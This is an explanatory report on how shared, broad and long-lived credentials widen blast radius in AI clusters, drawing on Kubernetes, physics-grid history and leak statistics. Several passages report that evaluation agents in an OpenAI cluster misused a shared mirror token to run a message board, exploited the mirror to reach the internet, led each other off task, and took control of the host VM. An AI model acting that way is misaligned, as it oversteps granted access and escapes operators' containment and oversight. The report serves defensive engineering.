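# Shared and long-lived credentials in AI infrastructure

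## Credentials, workloads and blast radius in an AI cluster

A credential is data, such as a password, API key, token or certificate, that a program presents to prove its identity or permissions. Companies that develop AI models train and test them on clusters, which are large groups of computers under one management system. Almost every job on a cluster needs credentials for tasks such as installing software, reading a dataset or saving results. The engineers who run a cluster often give many jobs the same credential and leave it valid for months or years, a practice much older than AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs commands and picks its own next step. When an agent runs inside a job, the job's credentials largely determine what the agent can reach, whom it can exchange messages with, and how quickly anyone can trace it and cut it off.

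A workload is a running unit of software, such as a container, a training job or one agent's attempt at a test. When a workload contacts a service, the service first establishes who is calling (authentication) and then whether that caller may do what it requests (authorisation). AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, uses the same division. A workload can have a valid identity but almost no authority. Kubernetes, the open-source system that many companies use to place containers on machines and keep them running, gives software its identities through service accounts. It creates a default account for every namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, that default account can do little more than look up which functions the cluster offers. An administrator must grant any further permissions separately.

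### Kinds of credential

The simplest credential is a static key, a fixed string that the service recognises. It works until somebody deletes or replaces it.

Most tokens on the web are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, with no proof required beyond possession. Under this specification, a server returns error 401 for an expired or revoked token, and error 403 for a valid token whose scope (the set of actions and resources it authorises) does not cover the request.

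A bearer token can be a random string that the service looks up in its own records, or it can carry the information itself. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines the usual format for the second kind. In its common signed form, such a token has a header, a set of claims and a signature. Each claim is a name with a value, and claims can state who issued the token, which account it concerns, which service should accept it and when it expires. Anyone who obtains a signed token can usually read the claims, because they are encoded but not encrypted. The issuer uses a key to compute the signature from the header and the claims, so if someone edits the expiry time, the signature no longer matches and the service should reject the token. Every claim the standard defines is optional, including expiry, and a signed token without an expiry time can still work after the engineer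 who created it has left.

Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* shows an example service account token. Its claims identify the service account, the pod that the token belongs to (a pod is a group of one or more containers), the machine the pod runs on and the intended audience. The token expires one hour after it is issued, which is also the default lifetime of the tokens that Kubernetes places in pods. When a workload presents such a token to the cluster, the cluster checks the signature, expiry time and audience, and confirms that the pod still exists.

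If access tokens expire after an hour, a job that runs all day needs a new one every hour. One solution is the refresh token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes as a second credential that the client sends only to the issuer and exchanges for a new access token of the same or narrower scope. If the refresh token lasts a year, anyone who copies it may have access for a year, even though each access token lasts only an hour.

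A signing key is more powerful than any of these. One component of Kubernetes signs service-account tokens with a private key, and another verifies them with the matching public key. A thief who copies an ordinary token gets its scope until it expires, but one who copies the private key can create tokens for any service account in the cluster and choose when they expire. Some systems use the same secret to sign and verify tokens, as in the worked example by Jones and colleagues, so every service that can verify a token can also forge one.

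### Where credentials sit in a research cluster

In a 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes a cluster of this sort. Each training or evaluation run got its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Inside it, an agent could have a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled each container's network access separately. It intended some workloads to run with no internet or tools, while others needed limited browsing or package installation. OpenAI wanted these controls to address several risks, including not knowing which model had done what on the network.

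Agents that write software need packages, the ready-made libraries that programmers normally download from public sites. OpenAI's cluster sent package requests to mirrors, internal servers that fetch packages from outside and store them, partly to reduce direct contact with the internet and partly for reliability. *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), an article from GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, describes a mirror as a full service that authenticates its callers, has vulnerabilities like other software and connects to the public internet. A mirror may also issue credentials. The one GitLab discusses has a function that exchanges an expiring token for a new one.

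The data store holds datasets, saved models and results. It normally checks credentials and does not issue them, but it may also hold a key that someone left in a configuration file.

Kubernetes consists of worker machines, called nodes, that run containers, and a control plane that manages them. The control plane includes an API server that receives requests, a scheduler that assigns pods to nodes, and a database that stores all of the API server's data. That data includes objects called Secrets, where administrators keep passwords and keys. The API server also issues service-account tokens, and every pod starts with one in a standard folder unless an administrator turns this feature off. A pod with no assigned service account uses its namespace's default account.

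Cloud providers add another source of credentials, the metadata service, which programs on a rented machine can query at a fixed network address for facts about that machine. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says the service also supplies temporary credentials for the machine's role, the set of permissions its owner has attached to it, and that AWS replaces these credentials automatically before they expire. A program on the machine needs no stored password to get them, and by default a program in a container there may be able to get them too. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* advises against allowing containers this access, because the machine has privileges, such as attaching network interfaces, that its pods should not usually have.

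Finally, a secrets manager stores passwords and keys and releases them to callers with the right permissions. A workload therefore needs one credential to fetch the others.

### Sharing, scope and lifetime

A shared credential is one that several workloads hold, so the service receiving it cannot tell them apart. A long-lived credential stays valid for months, for years or until someone revokes (disables) it. The same key is often shared, broad in scope and long-lived, and engineers often complain about these problems together. Hardt listed them separately when explaining why users should stop giving their passwords to outside applications. The applications gained overly broad access, users could not limit how long it lasted, and they could cut off one application only by changing the password, which cut off all of them.

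A credential can be shared, broad or long-lived without being the other two. Everyone at a one-day conference shares the Wi-Fi password, but it only gives internet access and stops working by evening. A plumber who borrows a building's master key for an afternoon has very broad access, but doesn't share the key with anyone. One person may keep a bicycle lock key for twenty years, but it opens only that lock.

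A credential in a cluster can be shared, long-lived or broad in scope without being the other two. Every pod on a machine may be able to fetch the same metadata credentials, but those expire soon and cover only what the machine's role allows, which can be modest. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service by default gives whoever creates a cluster full administrator permission, but the tokens that person logs in with last 15 minutes, according to AWS. An administrator can also give a single program a Kubernetes token that never expires but only lets it list the jobs in one namespace.

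Fixing one property of a credential doesn't fix the others. A token that expires after fifteen minutes can still be used to delete a cluster if it carries administrator permission. That permission lasts until someone removes it, and its holder can generate a new token whenever the old one expires.

How well revocation works depends on the kind of credential. An administrator can revoke a static key by deleting it from the service that recognises it. A signed token is harder to revoke, because a service that verifies the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer cannot detect the change. Kubernetes has no specific command for invalidating one of its short-lived tokens, so the administrator deletes the pod instead. Services that check tokens with the API server then refuse the token, but services that verify tokens on their own accept it until it expires, which takes at most an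 hour for a one-hour token.

Attributing an action to a workload depends on which name the log records. AWS describes an older way of linking its roles to Kubernetes users in which the audit log records the username that the administrator assigned to the role. The log doesn't show which person used the role unless the administrator has added a session name. Sharing permissions doesn't necessarily prevent attribution. Ten pods under one Kubernetes service account have the same permissions, but each pod's current token names that pod, so the API server can distinguish them as long as no pod uses another's token.

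Blast radius is everything a workload could read, change or disrupt if it misbehaved, including through further credentials it could obtain. Those further credentials can make the blast radius much larger than the scope of the credential the workload started with. To estimate it, an engineer lists what the workload's own credentials permit, looks for other credentials among the things the workload can now read, adds what those permit, and repeats until nothing new turns up. For example, read-only access to a namespace's Secrets puts a database inside the blast radius if one of the Secrets contains the database's password. GitLab also describes a route that involves no credential, in which a workload takes over a service and can then do whatever that service can do.

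### An agent as the holder

Most of these arrangements date from a time when ordinary software held the credentials. A build script with a token for the package mirror downloads the same list of packages on every run. If the token also permits uploads, that permission goes unused unless an intruder takes over the script. GitLab observes that a build client has no reason to call a mirror's administrative or token-refresh functions. An agent instead pursues a goal without a fixed list of calls. If a download fails, it may read the mirror's documentation, try an upload, or test whether the token works on another service, so whoever grants the credential has to consider every use it permits, including unintended ones. OpenAI also warns that agents can share discoveries and combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into routes that people may miss if they assess each weakness separately.

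### A thousand containers and one token

Suppose a team evaluates a new model by starting 1,000 containers, each with one agent and one task. Every agent needs to install packages from the same mirror, which requires a token, so the team creates a single token and copies it into all 1,000 containers. At OpenAI, many research workloads shared a mirror credential like this by design.

Sharing one package mirror token among 1,000 containers works well until one of them starts sending strange requests. The mirror's log shows all 1,000 under one name, so the engineer on duty has to match times and network addresses against other records to find the container responsible. Revoking the token cuts off that container's access to the mirror but also stops package installs on the other 999. If the token permits uploads, any agent can leave a file on the mirror for the rest to read, which lets 1,000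 supposedly separate runs communicate. If the token has no expiry date, a copy in a saved log still works after the evaluation ends, and a copy could leak from any of the 1,000 containers.

The team could make any one of three changes. Giving each of the 1,000 containers its own token would take some extra machinery, but the log would then identify each container, and the engineer could revoke one container's access without affecting the others. Agents with upload permission could still leave files for each other. Restricting the shared token to downloads would block the direct way of leaving files, but the log still wouldn't distinguish between containers. If the shared token expired after an hour, a leaked copy would soon stop working, but until then anyone who had it could use it to do whatever the 1,000 containers can.

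## What theory predicts about sharing, scope and lifetime

An engineer can estimate a workload's blast radius by listing what the workload can do, looking for further credentials and repeating. This is a search of a graph whose nodes (points) are workloads, credentials and resources, connected by edges (arrows). A "holds" edge runs from a workload to each credential it has, an "authorises" edge from a credential to each resource it opens, and an "exposes" edge from a resource to any credential that someone reading it could find. The blast radius is every resource reachable by following edges from the workload.

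Researchers who study agents already use similar definitions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in language-model agents, describes graph methods that count every resource a subject can access. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a broader list of what determines an agent's blast radius, adding network routes and services that will act on the agent's behalf.

### A small cluster, before and after a split

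Suppose three evaluation jobs, A, B and C, install packages from the same mirror and save their results in separate folders. The team gives all three jobs one token that can read the mirror and open all three folders. Somebody has also left a configuration file with a database password in C's folder. From job A, the arrows lead to the token, then to the mirror and the three folders, then from C's folder to the password and on to the database. Job A's blast radius is therefore five resources, although it needs only the mirror and its own folder.

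The team could replace the shared token with three tokens in either of two ways.

| Arrangement | Job A reaches | Job B reaches | Job C reaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared token | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Three tokens, each with the old permissions | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Three tokens, each for the mirror and one folder | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Splitting the token without narrowing its permissions doesn't change what any job can reach. The reduction from 15 to 7 comes from the narrower permissions, which the team couldn't impose while one token had to serve all three jobs. Job C can still reach the database because the password remains in its folder.

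This count treats a results folder and a production database as equally important. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, instead give each service a weight for the harm its compromise would cause. They add up the weights that each possible starting point can reach, multiply by the probability that this starting point is compromised, and sum the results:

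expected blast radius = Σ p(x) × (total weight reachable from x)

If every resource in the example has weight 1 and each job misbehaves with probability 0.01, the score falls from 0.15 to 0.07. The score counts a resource once for each job that can reach it, so it can overstate the expected harm but never understate it, however the failures are related.

Taipale and Lainio also include issuers in their graph. Someone who controls an issuer can create credentials for every service that depends on it. A company can limit the damage by dividing its services into groups with different issuers, although this slows calls between the groups. In a simulation with invented risk figures and a fixed limit on delay, using up to six issuers instead of one cut the expected impact by as much as 36%. That benefit disappears if services in different groups still accept tokens from a common issuer.

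Any such calculation depends on the graph having the right arrows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) excludes credentials and channels missing from the declared deployment, and Taipale and Lainio exclude attacks that spread through anything other than credentials. If a cluster contains a forgotten password or a mirror with an unknown flaw, the true blast radius can be larger than the calculated one. The choice of nodes matters too. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) acknowledges that its measure of blast radius doesn't distinguish reading a resource from deleting it. An engineer can make the distinction by drawing "read the folder" and "delete the folder" as separate nodes.

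### Wider reach

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers with many users. One of them, least privilege, requires every program and user to operate with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

A shared credential breaks this principle whenever its holders need different things, because its scope has to cover everything any of them needs. If 1,000 workloads each need one private folder and share a token, every workload can open 999 folders it doesn't need. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of uniform protection to a vault of diamonds, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. But if all 1,000 workloads only need to read the same packages, sharing a token doesn't give any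 of them extra access.

An attacker's reach grows fastest when each newly accessed resource exposes more credentials. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied this in a large organisation's Windows network. When an employee logs in to a machine, the machine stores a ticket that lets it act for that employee. An attacker who takes over the machine can use the ticket on every other machine where the employee has administrator rights, collect the tickets there, and continue. The paper calls this an identity snowball attack.

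Researchers built a graph of about 198,000 machines, 92,000 accounts and 63,000 security groups from eight and a half days of records in March 2007. Of 1,000 randomly chosen machines with at least one login, 981 gave an attacker a possible path to more than 1,000 others. A firewall might have blocked some of these paths in practice, and the researchers knew of no such attack inside a large company at the time.

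Some of the organisation's maintenance scripts logged in to many machines with a single powerful account, so an attacker who took over any of those machines could take over the rest. Dunagan and colleagues proposed that the powerful account should instead create a temporary account on each machine, with rights on that machine only, and delete it after the task. They converted one script this way with fewer than 20 lines of new code.

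Their software, also called Heat-ray, searched the graph for permissions and logins whose removal would break the most paths. It proposed 9,000 changes over ten rounds, and the researchers judged 1,745 of them practical. With those changes, the number of sampled machines with a path to more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 41. A simpler rule, which restricted each account with many logins and many privileges to one machine, left 776 such machines. Reviewing accounts one at a time evidently misses many paths that run through several accounts.

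*Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that when agents delegate work in a chain, and each passes on a narrower scope than its own, the blast radius can only shrink from one agent to the next. The proof covers only the authority that agents delegate to each other. It doesn't cover a password that the last agent finds in a file, which can lead to further access.

### A channel between workloads

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least common mechanism, is to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and depend on. They warned that every shared mechanism is a potential information path between its users. A shared credential opens such a path if it lets each holder write data that the others can read.

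The number of pairs of workloads that can communicate through a shared credential grows roughly with the square of the number of workloads holding it. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n workloads, so 1,000 containers that can all read and write one store form 499,500 pairs. Connecting each pair privately would take 499,500 separate links, but one shared token with upload permission also connects them all. OpenAI's agents built a message board on a package mirror with a shared credential, and they didn't need a software flaw to do it.

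Individual tokens with upload permission would leave this channel open, so the team would have to remove that permission or give each container a separate area that the other containers can't read.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run an untrusted program so that it could pass information only to its caller. Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson considered that impractical. A workable rule is that the confined program may call another program only if that program is trusted or is itself confined. A package mirror that many containers can write to and that connects to the internet is not confined, so a team that puts containers behind it is trusting it not to carry the containers' messages.

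A token that is truly read-only gives its holders no direct way to write to each other, so the 499,500 direct pairs fall to zero, but Lampson's examples show that some information can still leak. If a system prevents a file from being open for reading and writing at once, a program with read access can signal to one with write access, one bit at a time, by opening and closing the file. Two programs that can't write to any common file may still be able to signal through the load they put on a shared machine. Such channels can be very slow and noisy, and Lampson suggested limiting their capacity where blocking them is impractical. Making a cluster's token read-only therefore stops its holders from using it to leave each other whole files, and at worst they can still signal a few bits at a time.

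### Lost attribution and collective revocation

A service can't distinguish between workloads that present the same token. Saltzer and Schroeder traced this problem to a choice between two kinds of guard. One checks the caller's identity against a list of authorised users. The other accepts anyone with the right ticket without checking how they got it, so accountability can be hard to pinpoint. A shared bearer token works like such a ticket.

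Many users can share the same permissions and still be individually accountable. Saltzer and Schroeder described protection groups, in which a program carries one identifier for its user and another for a group the user belongs to. The access control list needs only the group's identifier, while the user's own identifier still shows who is accountable. Kubernetes pods that share a service account but have their own tokens work in much the same way.

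Revoking a credential removes its node from the graph, along with every path that runs through it, so revoking a shared token cuts off every holder. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar case in which a user, Doe, gives a colleague, Smith, an unforgeable ticket to a file and later regrets it. Doe can't disable Smith's copy of the ticket, so the only remedy is to destroy the file, which also disrupts everyone else with a legitimate ticket.

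Redell's solution gives each person a ticket that leads to a separate intermediate object, which points to the file. Destroying one person's object removes that person's access without affecting anyone else's. Separate tokens similarly let a cluster's engineers revoke one token and leave the rest working.

Poor attribution and collective revocation make each other worse. If an engineer can't tell which of 1,000 jobs is misbehaving, and the other 999 are expensive to interrupt, the engineer has good reason to wait, and the misbehaving job keeps its access in the meantime.

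### Services that act for their callers

A workload can also reach a resource without obtaining a credential for it, if a service with more authority acts on its behalf. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

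The compiler had both its own permissions and those of the user who ran it, and it couldn't specify which it was using for a given request. Hardy's solution was a capability, a ticket that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without a capability for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks. They also proved that capability systems and ordinary access control differ fundamentally.

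To include these cases, the graph needs an "acts for" edge from a workload to each service that will carry out its requests. OpenAI's mirror had internet access so that it could download packages. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the mirror to make it send other requests to the internet for them. Individual tokens wouldn't have fixed the flaw, but they matter when a service tries to check whether its caller is entitled to the result, because with a shared token the service can check only what the whole group is allowed to do.

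### Counting on one agent in a thousand

Suppose each of the 1,000 agents independently misbehaves with probability 0.001. The chance that none misbehaves is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Adding the 1,000 probabilities would give 100%. Taipale and Lainio recommend replacing their additive score with an explicit model of joint failures when the probabilities are large or strongly dependent.

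Giving each agent its own token doesn't change the 63% chance that at least one agent misbehaves. Separate tokens can only limit what that agent reaches and make it easier to find and stop. If each agent has a private folder and one shared token opens them all, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 folders are exposed to a misbehaving agent, or an average of 632 exposed folders per evaluation. If each token opens only its own agent's folder, the average is one.

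These figures hold only if the agents fail independently, which copies of one model do not. They have the same weights (the numbers that training produces), often the same instructions, and sometimes the same broken task. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the cybersecurity evaluation where its agents misbehaved had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also attributes some of the misbehaviour to messages that led other agents to deviate from their goals, so a shared channel can itself spread failures.

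In all three cases in the table, each agent has an average probability of misbehaving of 0.001. In the first, agents misbehave independently. In the second, one evaluation in 100 contains a fault that makes each agent misbehave with probability 0.1, and no agent misbehaves in the other 99. In the third, either every agent misbehaves or none does.

| How agents misbehave | Chance of at least one per evaluation | Average folders exposed, shared token | Average folders exposed, separate tokens |
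|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 632 | 1 |
| In one faulty evaluation out of 100 | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| All together or not at all | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

The more the agents fail together, the less separate tokens reduce the average exposure. When all 1,000 misbehave at once, each can open its own folder, so the total is the same as with a shared token, and only removing permissions that no agent needs would reduce it. The faulty evaluation is probably closer to what happened at OpenAI than either extreme, and in that case separate tokens still cut the average exposure by a factor of ten. But about 100 agents would misbehave in that case, and the table leaves out anything they could achieve by working together.

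### What a short lifetime limits

Shortening a token's lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works. A thief who copies a token at a random moment in its lifetime can use it for another 30 minutes on average if it lasts an hour, and another six months if it lasts a year. Saltzer and Schroeder described passwords with an expiry date or a limited number of uses for the same purpose. Short lifetimes are especially useful against copies in old logs, since most will have expired before anyone finds them.

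Short-lived tokens protect much less against a workload that misbehaves while it is running. A job that runs for a day with one-hour tokens renews its token about 24 times and never loses access. Each renewal succeeds because the issuer checks that the request comes from the right workload, and it does. A thief who controls the workload can renew in the same way.

Dunagan and colleagues tested a similar idea on their login records. They assumed that every machine destroyed an employee's ticket immediately after login and no login they had observed would happen again. From a typical starting machine, an attacker could still reach more than 700 other machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days, because other employees kept logging in and leaving fresh tickets.

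A short lifetime does help once somebody notices the problem. Suppose an engineer detects a misbehaving job after six hours and tells the issuer to stop renewing its token. With one-hour tokens, the job loses access within another hour, even at services that don't check with the issuer whether a token is still valid. With a one-year token, those services could go on accepting it for months. The lifetime limits how long the job keeps access after the engineer acts, but the six hours before that depend on monitoring and attribution.

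An agent that makes one request a second can make 3,600 requests before its first one-hour token expires, and one of them might uncover a static key or create a new account. The agent's access then lasts as long as that key or account does. To find out how long a workload could keep its access, an engineer therefore has to check the lifetime of every credential in its blast radius, including any it could create.

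## Why operators share credentials, and how common it is

An operator that gives every workload its own short-lived credential has to issue, deliver and renew thousands of them. Copying one long-lived key into every container avoids that work. OpenAI doesn't explain why its workloads shared one mirror credential. After agents misused it, OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July 2026 and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, so sharing it was evidently convenient but not essential.

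Particle physicists have explained in much more detail why they shared credentials. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG) connects data centres in many countries that process data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its operators run enormous numbers of jobs on machines that belong to other institutions, and many of these jobs contain code written by individual scientists. The operators shared credentials between jobs, and this caused problems, long before anyone ran AI agents on a cluster.

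### Pilot jobs on the physics grid

Scientists using computing grids originally proved who they were with X.509 certificates, files that link a person's name to a cryptographic key. Each job carried credentials derived from its owner's certificate, and the data centre checked them when the job arrived. One scientist might submit thousands of jobs at a time, so the centres checked the same credentials repeatedly. The *Report of the Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Working Group* (2013) describes this as obviously inefficient.

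Pilot jobs reduced this work. A pilot is a placeholder that an experiment sends to a data centre. The centre authenticates the pilot once, and the pilot then fetches scientists' jobs from a central queue and runs them one after another. This could make it difficult to trace a job back to the scientist who submitted it.

*A Mediated Definite Delegation Model allowing for Certified Grid Job Submission* (Schreiner, Betev and colleagues, 2011) analysed the security of ALICE, one of the collider's four large experiments, which then had about 1,000 users and up to 35,000 processor cores at 75 data centres. Each pilot carried a credential derived from the certificate of a site or grid operator. The pilot had to fetch input files and save results for whichever scientist's job it was running, so its credential let it act as any ALICE user. The jobs ran under the same local account as the pilot and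 were not isolated from it. A malicious job could therefore copy the pilot's credential and impersonate any user. It could also leave a process running that interfered with the next scientist's job.

The pilot's credential was shared and very broad, but it didn't have to be long-lived. Typically, a storage service held a credential valid for a month and gave the pilots credentials derived from it that lasted about a day. ALICE also gave each job its own token for reading and writing files, and revoked it when the job finished. These precautions did little to contain a malicious job, because the job could reach the much more powerful pilot credential.

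The data centres couldn't tell one scientist's jobs from another's, so if a job attacked another system, the centre's only countermeasure was to block all of ALICE's jobs on the affected machine or site.

WLCG first tried to fix this with gLExec, a program that checked each scientist's own credential and then ran their job under a separate local account. WLCG's *gLExec Deployment Tracking* records that the grid's management board decided in May 2013 to install it at every site, even though some experiments weren't ready to use it. A new plan froze the rollout in February 2016. According to later recommendations from a WLCG working group, most experiments never adopted gLExec, and switching between accounts on Linux requires special privileges, which caused several problems.

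Schreiner and colleagues had also objected earlier that gLExec needed a copy of the scientist's credential, with all of the scientist's permissions, on the machine running the job. Using gLExec everywhere would have spread thousands of these credentials across the grid, where a thief could use any of them to impersonate its owner.

Containers offered a simpler way to separate the jobs. The WLCG working group recommended that the pilot keep the experiment's credential and start each scientist's job in a container that hides the pilot's files and processes. The job may have its own credentials, but they must not let it fetch more jobs from the queue. By 2023, pilots at most sites ran scientists' jobs in containers, according to WLCG (2023). *Using Apptainer in a Pilot-based Distributed Workload* describes the same method in GlideinWMS, a pilot system that runs close to a million jobs at once.

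The working group also divided the task of tracing a job between data centres and experiments. The data centre must be able to link suspicious activity to a particular pilot, and the experiment must be able to link that pilot's activity to a scientist. In a 2017 test, all the experiments could supply enough information to cover a significant part of the tracing that data centres once had to do. If an experiment is too slow to suspend a troublesome user, a data centre may still suspend the whole experiment.

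The grid therefore kept the shared pilot credential but moved it where jobs could not access it. An AI company could likewise keep its package mirror token outside its agents' containers. This protects the token only as long as the agents can't escape those containers, and in July 2026 two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

### The load on the issuer

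The grid is now replacing X.509 certificates with tokens that authorise particular operations. In 2024 CMS, another of the collider's experiments, moved an average of 900,000 files a day between data centres, and its software uses seven tokens for each transfer. In *CMS Token Transition*, Bockelman, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) estimated how many tokens the issuer would have to create if each file had its own, and how many if files in the same dataset shared them.

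| Who shares the tokens | Token lifetime | Tokens per day | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: each file has its own | Any | Over 6 million | About 70 |
| Files in the same dataset | One hour | 50,000 | 0.58 |
| Files in the same dataset | One week | 40,000 | 0.46 |

Sharing tokens within a dataset cuts the issuer's load by a factor of more than 100. Extending their lifetime from an hour to a week cuts it by only another 20%, because most transfers finish within an hour. Reducing this load is therefore a much better reason to share tokens than to extend their lifetime.

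CMS also plans to share one token among all the computing jobs in a workflow. These jobs typically process the same dataset, and the token will be able to read and write only the relevant data. Even with this sharing, the issuer will need to create 35,000 to 200,000 one-hour tokens every hour by the 2030s, or 10 to 55 a second. Jobs get little access they don't need under this plan, although those in the same workflow could still overwrite each other's results. CMS's current tokens cover much broader areas of storage, and it plans to narrow them over several years.

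Bockelman and colleagues consider tens of tokens a second a moderate rate. By that standard, an AI evaluation with 1,000 containers is a very small load. If each container had its own one-hour token, the issuer would create one roughly every four seconds, or about 17 a second for the first minute if all the containers started together. The load could matter to a company that starts hundreds of thousands of short-lived containers, but it doesn't explain why a cluster would share one token among 1,000.

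### Outages and expiry

Short-lived tokens make every job depend on the issuer. If the issuer goes down for two hours, jobs with one-hour tokens start to fail, while jobs with week-long tokens mostly continue. CMS wants its grid to be down for well under 1% of the year. Bockelman and colleagues estimate that with one-hour tokens, the issuer would have to be available 99.7% of the time, which allows about 26 hours of downtime a year. With one-week tokens, the issuer could be down for a few days a year. CMS is aiming for one-hour tokens, but the tokens it uses to submit pilots still last a week.

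Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, chose a three-hour lifetime for its tokens. It wanted them to expire quickly because they travel with jobs to many different sites, where they are most exposed to theft. But staff also need time to step in when one of the services behind the tokens has a problem, as Dykstra, Altunay and colleagues explain in *Fermilab's Transition to Token Authentication* (2025).

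IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, had to build its own token issuer to move its data transfers from X.509 certificates to tokens. *IceCube Takes Flight with Pelican* (2026) reports lessons from the move, including some about the availability of outside services, the detail in error messages and the handling of tokens. It also describes the migration as largely successful and the new system as significantly easier to use.

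Engineers who worry that expiring tokens will cause outages can reasonably allow some extra time. At Fermilab and CMS, this concern justifies tokens that last for hours or days, but not giving a job a key that lasts for years.

### The first secret

A container that fetches its passwords from a secrets manager needs a way to prove its identity before it has any of them. At Fermilab, a scientist proves their identity by logging in through a web browser. The issuer then creates a refresh token that lasts four weeks and can be renewed indefinitely. A secure server stores this token and uses it to obtain the three-hour tokens for the scientist's jobs.

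Automated scripts can't log in through a browser, so when Fermilab adds one, an operator logs in on its behalf and gets a long-lived credential that lets the script keep running without further help. Fermilab built a central service to hold these credentials, partly to avoid storing them on many machines. Fermilab's jobs carry only short-lived tokens, but the system still relies on long-lived credentials that somebody has to protect.

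AI clusters start most of their containers automatically, so they have the same problem. A quick solution is to put a key in the container image, the template for new containers. Every container started from that image then has the same key, and replacing the key means rebuilding the image. Kubernetes gives its pods tokens that avoid this inside the cluster, but an outside service may not accept them.

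### Services, clouds and old software

Operators can only use the kinds of credentials that the receiving service accepts. Fermilab had to keep sending old certificates with its jobs because some sites and services couldn't yet handle tokens.

Many AI services give developers a static key by default. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) looked at the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding and managing credentials, found that setup guides for popular tools often tell developers to put a key directly into a configuration file. In 2025 it found 24,008 different secrets in such files on the public part of GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, and confirmed that 2,117 worked.

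Billing can also encourage sharing. If a provider charges a whole team through one account, it is simplest for the team to share one key. Some companies sell access to many providers' models through a single account, so one key may cover models from competing developers.

Signed tokens are harder to set up for a company that uses several clouds, because a service accepts a token only if it trusts the issuer. If machines in three clouds need to reach ten services, and each cloud has its own issuer, engineers may have to set up as many as 30 trust relationships. With a static key, each service only has to recognise one string. The grid has a similar problem with commercial clouds. WLCG notes that the authorities that issue the clouds' certificates don't belong to the federation whose certificates the grid normally trusts.

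Converting existing software can take years. GlideinWMS used to rely on a single certificate to submit pilots, give jobs access to an experiment's services and secure communication between its own components. *Addressing tokens dynamic generation, propagation, storage and renewal* (Coimbra and Mambelli, 2025) lists six purposes that now each have their own credentials. Operators can prepare these by hand for a few sites, but this becomes harder with hundreds of sites and tokens that expire quickly. The developers therefore wrote software that generates a credential for each site when the system needs it. They also had to reorganise their code, because adding a new type of credential had meant editing many functions. GlideinWMS had a working prototype with tokens in 2019 and used them in production in 2022.

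Dykstra and colleagues describe Fermilab's transition from certificates to tokens as a very large undertaking. The laboratory rewrote its job submission system from scratch, created a program for obtaining tokens, and updated its permissions database, file transfer tool and other components. All of its experiments have used tokens in their grid jobs since early 2023, but two years later some workflows still carried the old certificates as well. A new AI cluster doesn't have two decades of physics software to convert, so its transition would probably take less work.

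### Keys that seem harmless or hard to replace

Engineers can consider a token safe to share because they wrongly believe it only downloads packages. OpenAI's timeline calls its shared mirror credentials "reader" credentials, but agents used them to write messages on the mirror.

Developers may be similarly relaxed about keys in private code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories (code collections) it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian suggests that developers take less care when they think outsiders can't see their work. Internal code may also contain more connections to databases and other private systems, which would give developers more secrets to leave behind.

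The longer a team shares a key, the harder it becomes to replace. Developers copy it into build systems, repositories, container images and the settings of other companies' products, until nobody has a complete list of the places that use it. If the team changes the key but misses one of those places, something breaks. GitGuardian says many teams respond by leaving the key alone, even after it has leaked. A key shared to save effort can therefore stay in use for years.

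### How long leaked keys last

No survey by GitGuardian or the other companies discussed here counts how many workloads in an AI cluster hold the same credential. The best available data covers credential lifetimes and comes mainly from leaked keys.

GitGuardian scanned 1.94 billion commits (saved code changes) that developers published on GitHub in 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than in 2024. About 1.3 million were for AI services, an increase of 81%. These totals depend partly on how much code people publish and on which types of key GitGuardian can recognise, and it added 105 detectors during the year.

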